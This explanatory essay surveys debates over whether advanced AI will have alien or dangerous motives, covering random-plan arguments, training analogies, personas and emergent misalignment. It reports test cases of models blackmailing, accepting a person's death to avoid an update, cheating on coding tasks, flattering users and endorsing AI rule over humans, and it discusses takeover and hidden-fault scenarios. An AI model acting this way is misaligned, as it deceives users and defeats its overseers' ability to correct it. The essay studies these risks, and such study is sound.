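Rob Bensinger tried to set out the essentials in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay that MIRI published. He used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do original work in all the hard sciences. He had been recommending Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin*, but found it rather long and thought it dwelt on particular technical problems.

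Bensinger asked readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all writable plans, weighted by length, and knowing only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast-running software copies of human brains. He expected that pressing a button to carry out this plan would kill all humans, "with very high probability".

The space here consists of plans, and the draw is from those that work. If w is the weight of a set of plans, the chance he describes is

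P(everyone dies, given success) = w(deadly plans that succeed) ÷ w(plans that succeed).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a search that keeps only capable minds, so the many plans that fail don't affect the result.

Bensinger expected a deadly plan because almost any very ambitious project is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People's bodies, food and water are resources, and people are a threat because they might build a rival AI. He therefore thought the danger came from the task itself, and didn't need to assume that the AI wants to harm anyone.

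Whether most successful plans are deadly depends on how many plans seize the resources people need and how much doing so helps them succeed. Suppose one plan in a million seizes those resources, such a plan succeeds once in 10^20 cases, and any other plan succeeds once in 10^30. Successful plans that seize resources would then outnumber other successful plans by 10,000 to one. If seizing resources made a plan only a thousand times as likely to succeed, the others would outnumber them by 1,000 to one. Bensinger doesn't estimate either quantity.

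People who know that a plan would work usually know other things about it too, such as who made it. The Apollo programme achieved an extraordinary goal without endangering humanity, which surprised nobody because human engineers had made the plan. Bensinger accepted this point about human plans but argued that machine learning was on track to produce things more like random plans than the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns", after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. In a note he conceded that neither is a particularly good approximation of a trained system. He meant that people trust plans because the plans are weak or because human brains made them, and that neither reason will apply to powerful AI.

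The thought experiment therefore can't support a forecast without an account of what training produces. Bensinger gave part of one when he considered AIs that learn to imitate people. He wrote that you don't need to be a human to model humans, just as you don't need to be a cloud to model clouds. He expected most ways of imitating people extremely well to involve a complex and alien process. This argument again counts possibilities, and training may strongly favour some ways of imitating people over others. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that training is more accurately described as a random sample of the simple networks that fit the data than of all the networks that do. The experiments on random networks support this correction, but nobody knows whether the simplest good imitator of people would have human-like motives.

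Bensinger's essay also quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky came very close to the random-draw reading. Yudkowsky told Aryeh Englander that the less people can trust arguments about the future, the more they should expect the solar system to end up in "a randomized configuration". Almost no such configuration contains humans. He offered this as an aid to intuition, not as a fully valid argument. Englander replied that someone unsure which theory of AI is right should give some weight to the optimistic theories.

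Englander's reply is reasonable, but the draw also has a problem. Nobody can predict how the atoms of the solar system will be arranged next year, yet we can be fairly sure the arrangement will include people, because we know how people stay alive. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to end human life. If he is right, the danger comes from what the superintelligence does, and our inability to predict the arrangement adds little to it.

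### Motives that fit the same training

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that training an AI hard on an exact measure of success doesn't make that measure its goal. He and Soares developed the point in their 2025 book. In its online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they grant that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. But they think many different goals could make an AI act this way, and that these goals would lead to very different behaviour in new situations.

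In this version, the space is the set of motives that would produce the behaviour developers reward. Gradient descent produces one of them, or more likely a mixture of several, and developers can't see which. Yudkowsky and Soares think the target is small because most of these motives would have terrible results if a superintelligence pursued them. This set is far smaller than the set of all possible minds, but the claim still needs a measure of how likely training is to produce each motive, since training may favour the good ones or the bad ones.

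*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, uses a comparison with evolution to argue that training won't favour good minds. Its example is a squirrel that hides nuts for the winter. A squirrel that wanted descendants and understood winter might store its nuts more cleverly. A few studies found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. But the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter before they had brains that could plan for it, and natural selection could produce a hoarding instinct much more easily than an understanding of why hoarding helps.

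The human taste for sugar evolved in a similar way, because linking pleasure to sweetness was easier than linking it to a concept of nutrition. Now that people can make whatever tastes best, the tastiest foods are often unhealthy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work the same way, strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves an AI's results at the time. They suspect it has already given chatbots a basic impulse to flatter users, which becomes dangerous when a user is close to psychosis. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has looked inside a chatbot and found that impulse working as they describe.

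In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". If it spent even a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference, people could live very well. The game developer who would have been happy with a small share of an AI's effort had a similar hope. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the preference can go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the people it keeps, much as humans who love nature might still remove its cruellest parasites.

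These examples are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. They show that a phrase like "caring about people" covers many different goals, but not how often training would produce a bad one. For instance, an AI that has read a great deal about what people mean by freedom may be unlikely to count worms.

In the same text, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest the older argument on the number of human values, and they think it matters much more whether an AI would let people correct it. They say they don't consider the endlessly repeated experience from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay a plausible outcome, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value but one could almost surely stop it before finishing the job. They also write that giving an AI all human values is no harder than getting it to adopt a goal that points to those values indirectly, though they call even the indirect approach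 a "pipe dream" with today's methods.

### Objections to the comparison with evolution

Barnett continued his dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay with two colleagues from the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three argued that evolution and gradient descent have little in common beyond making repeated small adjustments towards an objective. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network.

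The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Barnett and colleagues compared evolution to training a program that will itself train a network. It is no surprise if the final network has quirks that nobody could predict from the original objective. They considered gradient descent much closer to the learning within one person's brain. They wrote that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very reliably come to condemn it too.

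This is a strong objection to using evolution to estimate how far an AI's motives will stray from what its developers wanted, but a weaker reason to expect the right motives. Gradient descent corrects errors, so it can't distinguish "help the user" from "make the user say you helped" if both fit every training example. The lending example has a similar limit. The medieval Church condemned interest, and many merchants who grew up with that teaching devised contracts that paid lenders interest under another name.

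Barnett and colleagues also disputed the evidence in the book's supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives". An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests. In another test, nine of ten models from several companies were willing, or acted as if they were willing, to let a person die to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

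The critics answered that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a real person and real people blackmail and flatter each other. They are right that the list is poor evidence for alien motives. If alien drives would lead to failures like these nine times in ten, and flawed imitation of people would do so eight times in ten, then observing the failures multiplies the odds of alien drives by only 9/8. Some of the supplement's other examples are harder to explain as imitation. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to protect Minecraft players by repeatedly walling them into a small box.

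They next objected to the claim that many goals could produce friendly behaviour. They imagined a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take the poisoning seriously without specific evidence. This is a good criticism of anyone who treats the number of possible motives as a probability. But people trust the co-worker because, in their long experience, few co-workers are poisoners. With AI, the two sides disagree about what to expect before they see any friendly behaviour, and the cookie example doesn't help settle that disagreement.

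The essay's title refers to a broader complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to behave well, but they count its bad behaviour as support for their theory. Barnett and colleagues objected that a theory which predicts trouble only from future superintelligences can't fail any test available now. In the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader defended reasoning ahead of the evidence, since some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, and added that when researchers demonstrate dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial. Both complaints have some merit. The theory would be easier to assess if its supporters named in advance a result from current models that would make them less worried.

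### Characters that one model can play

Other writers think the most useful space to consider is already inside the model. To predict text well, a language model has to represent many kinds of people. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described such models as simulators, distinct from the characters they simulate.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, developed this idea at Anthropic and credited it to janus and several others. On their account, a model learns from human text to simulate a huge number of characters, or "personas", including people, robots and other fictional AIs. The later training that turns the model into a chatbot selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant.

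One way to make this precise is to treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant. If the example shows the Assistant giving answer y to request x, then

P(persona, given the example) ∝ P(persona) × P(y, given x and the persona).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Characters who would be likely to give that answer gain probability, and the rest lose it. Marks and colleagues thought a strict version of this, in which training does nothing else, was probably too strong.

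The target is larger in this space, because helpful, decent characters are common in human writing. A study that Marks and colleagues describe found that models represent the Assistant much as they represent helpful human professionals. But the target is still small for traits that developers want and few characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. The proposed remedy is to write more characters with these traits. In a 2026 experiment, adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the text a model first learned from made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

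Existing stories about AI are part of the problem. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, a remark about hiding a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", an example early writers had used to illustrate how alien an AI's goals could be. Marks and colleagues thought it very unlikely that any of Claude's later training had rewarded such a goal. More likely, the model gave a goal that had become typical of AI characters in texts about dangerous AI.

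### Who is playing the part

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the character a model plays determines what the model would do if it became far more capable. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. They conclude that the motives to worry about belong to the system that makes the predictions, not to the people it predicts.

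Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth" (a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. A view between these is that the model has a simple mechanism for switching characters. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, this mechanism might keep switching until a character held the user's attention, even if none of the characters had that goal.

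In one relevant experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. Heads means the model gets an easy probability problem, and tails means it must write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before its chatbot training, the model usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

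So the later training affected more than what the Assistant says. This is some evidence against the view that the model merely runs a character, but the preference is one the Assistant would have, and it isn't alien. Marks and colleagues didn't think the evidence so far settled the matter.

They expect the character to explain most of an assistant's behaviour for two reasons. Later training may teach the model little that it couldn't already do, and reusing an existing character is an easy way to fit that training. They admit that both reasons could weaken. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became goal-directed through reward alone, with no human character to build on. More training by reward might therefore produce motives that don't belong to the Assistant. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. In a shorter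 summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic likewise said it was confident that the account is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete.

### What insecure code changed

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported surprising evidence about how a model's traits are connected. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with code that contains security flaws, without telling the user about the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

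Control models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so further training on code was not enough to cause the change. Control models trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved if the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a computer security class, so the insecure code had this effect only when the assistant supplied it unasked.

The formula for personas gives a natural explanation of what Betley and colleagues found. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model might play are malicious, and that a malicious character slips a flaw into half the programs it writes, while a decent one does so in one program out of a thousand. After a single flawed program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 83%. If the user asked for the flaw and both kinds of character would usually comply, the probability hardly changes. The numbers are invented,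 and a real model would also have to account for careless programmers, but the findings follow the same pattern.

According to Marks and colleagues, researchers later found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after training of this kind. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the bad behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training drew on something the model had already learned from human text.

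These results bear on the small-target argument because they are direct evidence that an AI's good qualities are not independent. As in the example of 40 features, when qualities change together, a good result can be much more likely, but one mistake can also spoil many of them at once. Betley and colleagues demonstrated the harmful effect. Their experiment doesn't show that training a model to do one good thing makes it good in general, although the experiment with stories about AIs is some evidence for this.

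Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the finding in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* and call it a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They now expect relatively weak AIs to be more useful than they had thought. They doubt that the finding helps with superintelligence, partly because the model's concept of goodness is probably flawed and might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. A little training also easily turned a polite model hostile, which they see as evidence that its behaviour depends on a changeable role and not on its concept of goodness.

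Marks and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives nobody could anticipate. If they are right, researchers could use human examples to learn what those traits look like, then search for them inside a model. The experiments fit this view well, but researchers who look only for human vices could miss other kinds of motive.

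### Reasons for concern that don't count minds

Much of Bensinger's case doesn't depend on the idea of a space of minds or plans. He argues that people should be pessimistic about any new and complicated software on which lives depend, particularly if its makers are competing to finish first and can't see how it works. He points out that robust software usually lags far behind ordinary software, and that developers can't safely let an AI do the things they most need it to learn to avoid, such as killing people.

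These are good grounds for expecting failures, but software fails constantly and people repair it. To conclude that AI would cause extinction, Bensinger needs a failure that leaves nobody able to repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares provide this step in their book by separating the time before an AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Engineers' ideas have to work once an AI has that ability, but they can only be tested beforehand.

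Barnett and colleagues replied that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, they are hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and people can observe problems and fix them. They added that OpenAI's models had become more controllable with each version from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company kept correcting faults. This argument assumes that faults in the middle stage will resemble those in the final stage. An AI that could sometimes resist correction might also have a reason to hide faults it would otherwise have shown.

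People can also fear AIs without thinking they will be alien. A reader of the Mechanize essay called the dispute about alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Marks and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the Assistant thinks people have mistreated it and sabotages its developer out of resentment. Barnett and his co-authors reject the forecast of extinction but still consider flattery and cheating for reward plausible risks, because models already do both.

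*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, not one that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can. Its author agrees that strange motives would be a serious problem in an AI pursuing its own goals that way, and thinks even minor flaws in human-like motives might be. But the author believes that aiming for safe instruction-following leaves much more room for error. An AI of that kind could have odd tastes in prose or puzzles without endangering anyone, provided it remained unwilling to deceive or overpower people even when doing so would make an instruction easier to carry out.
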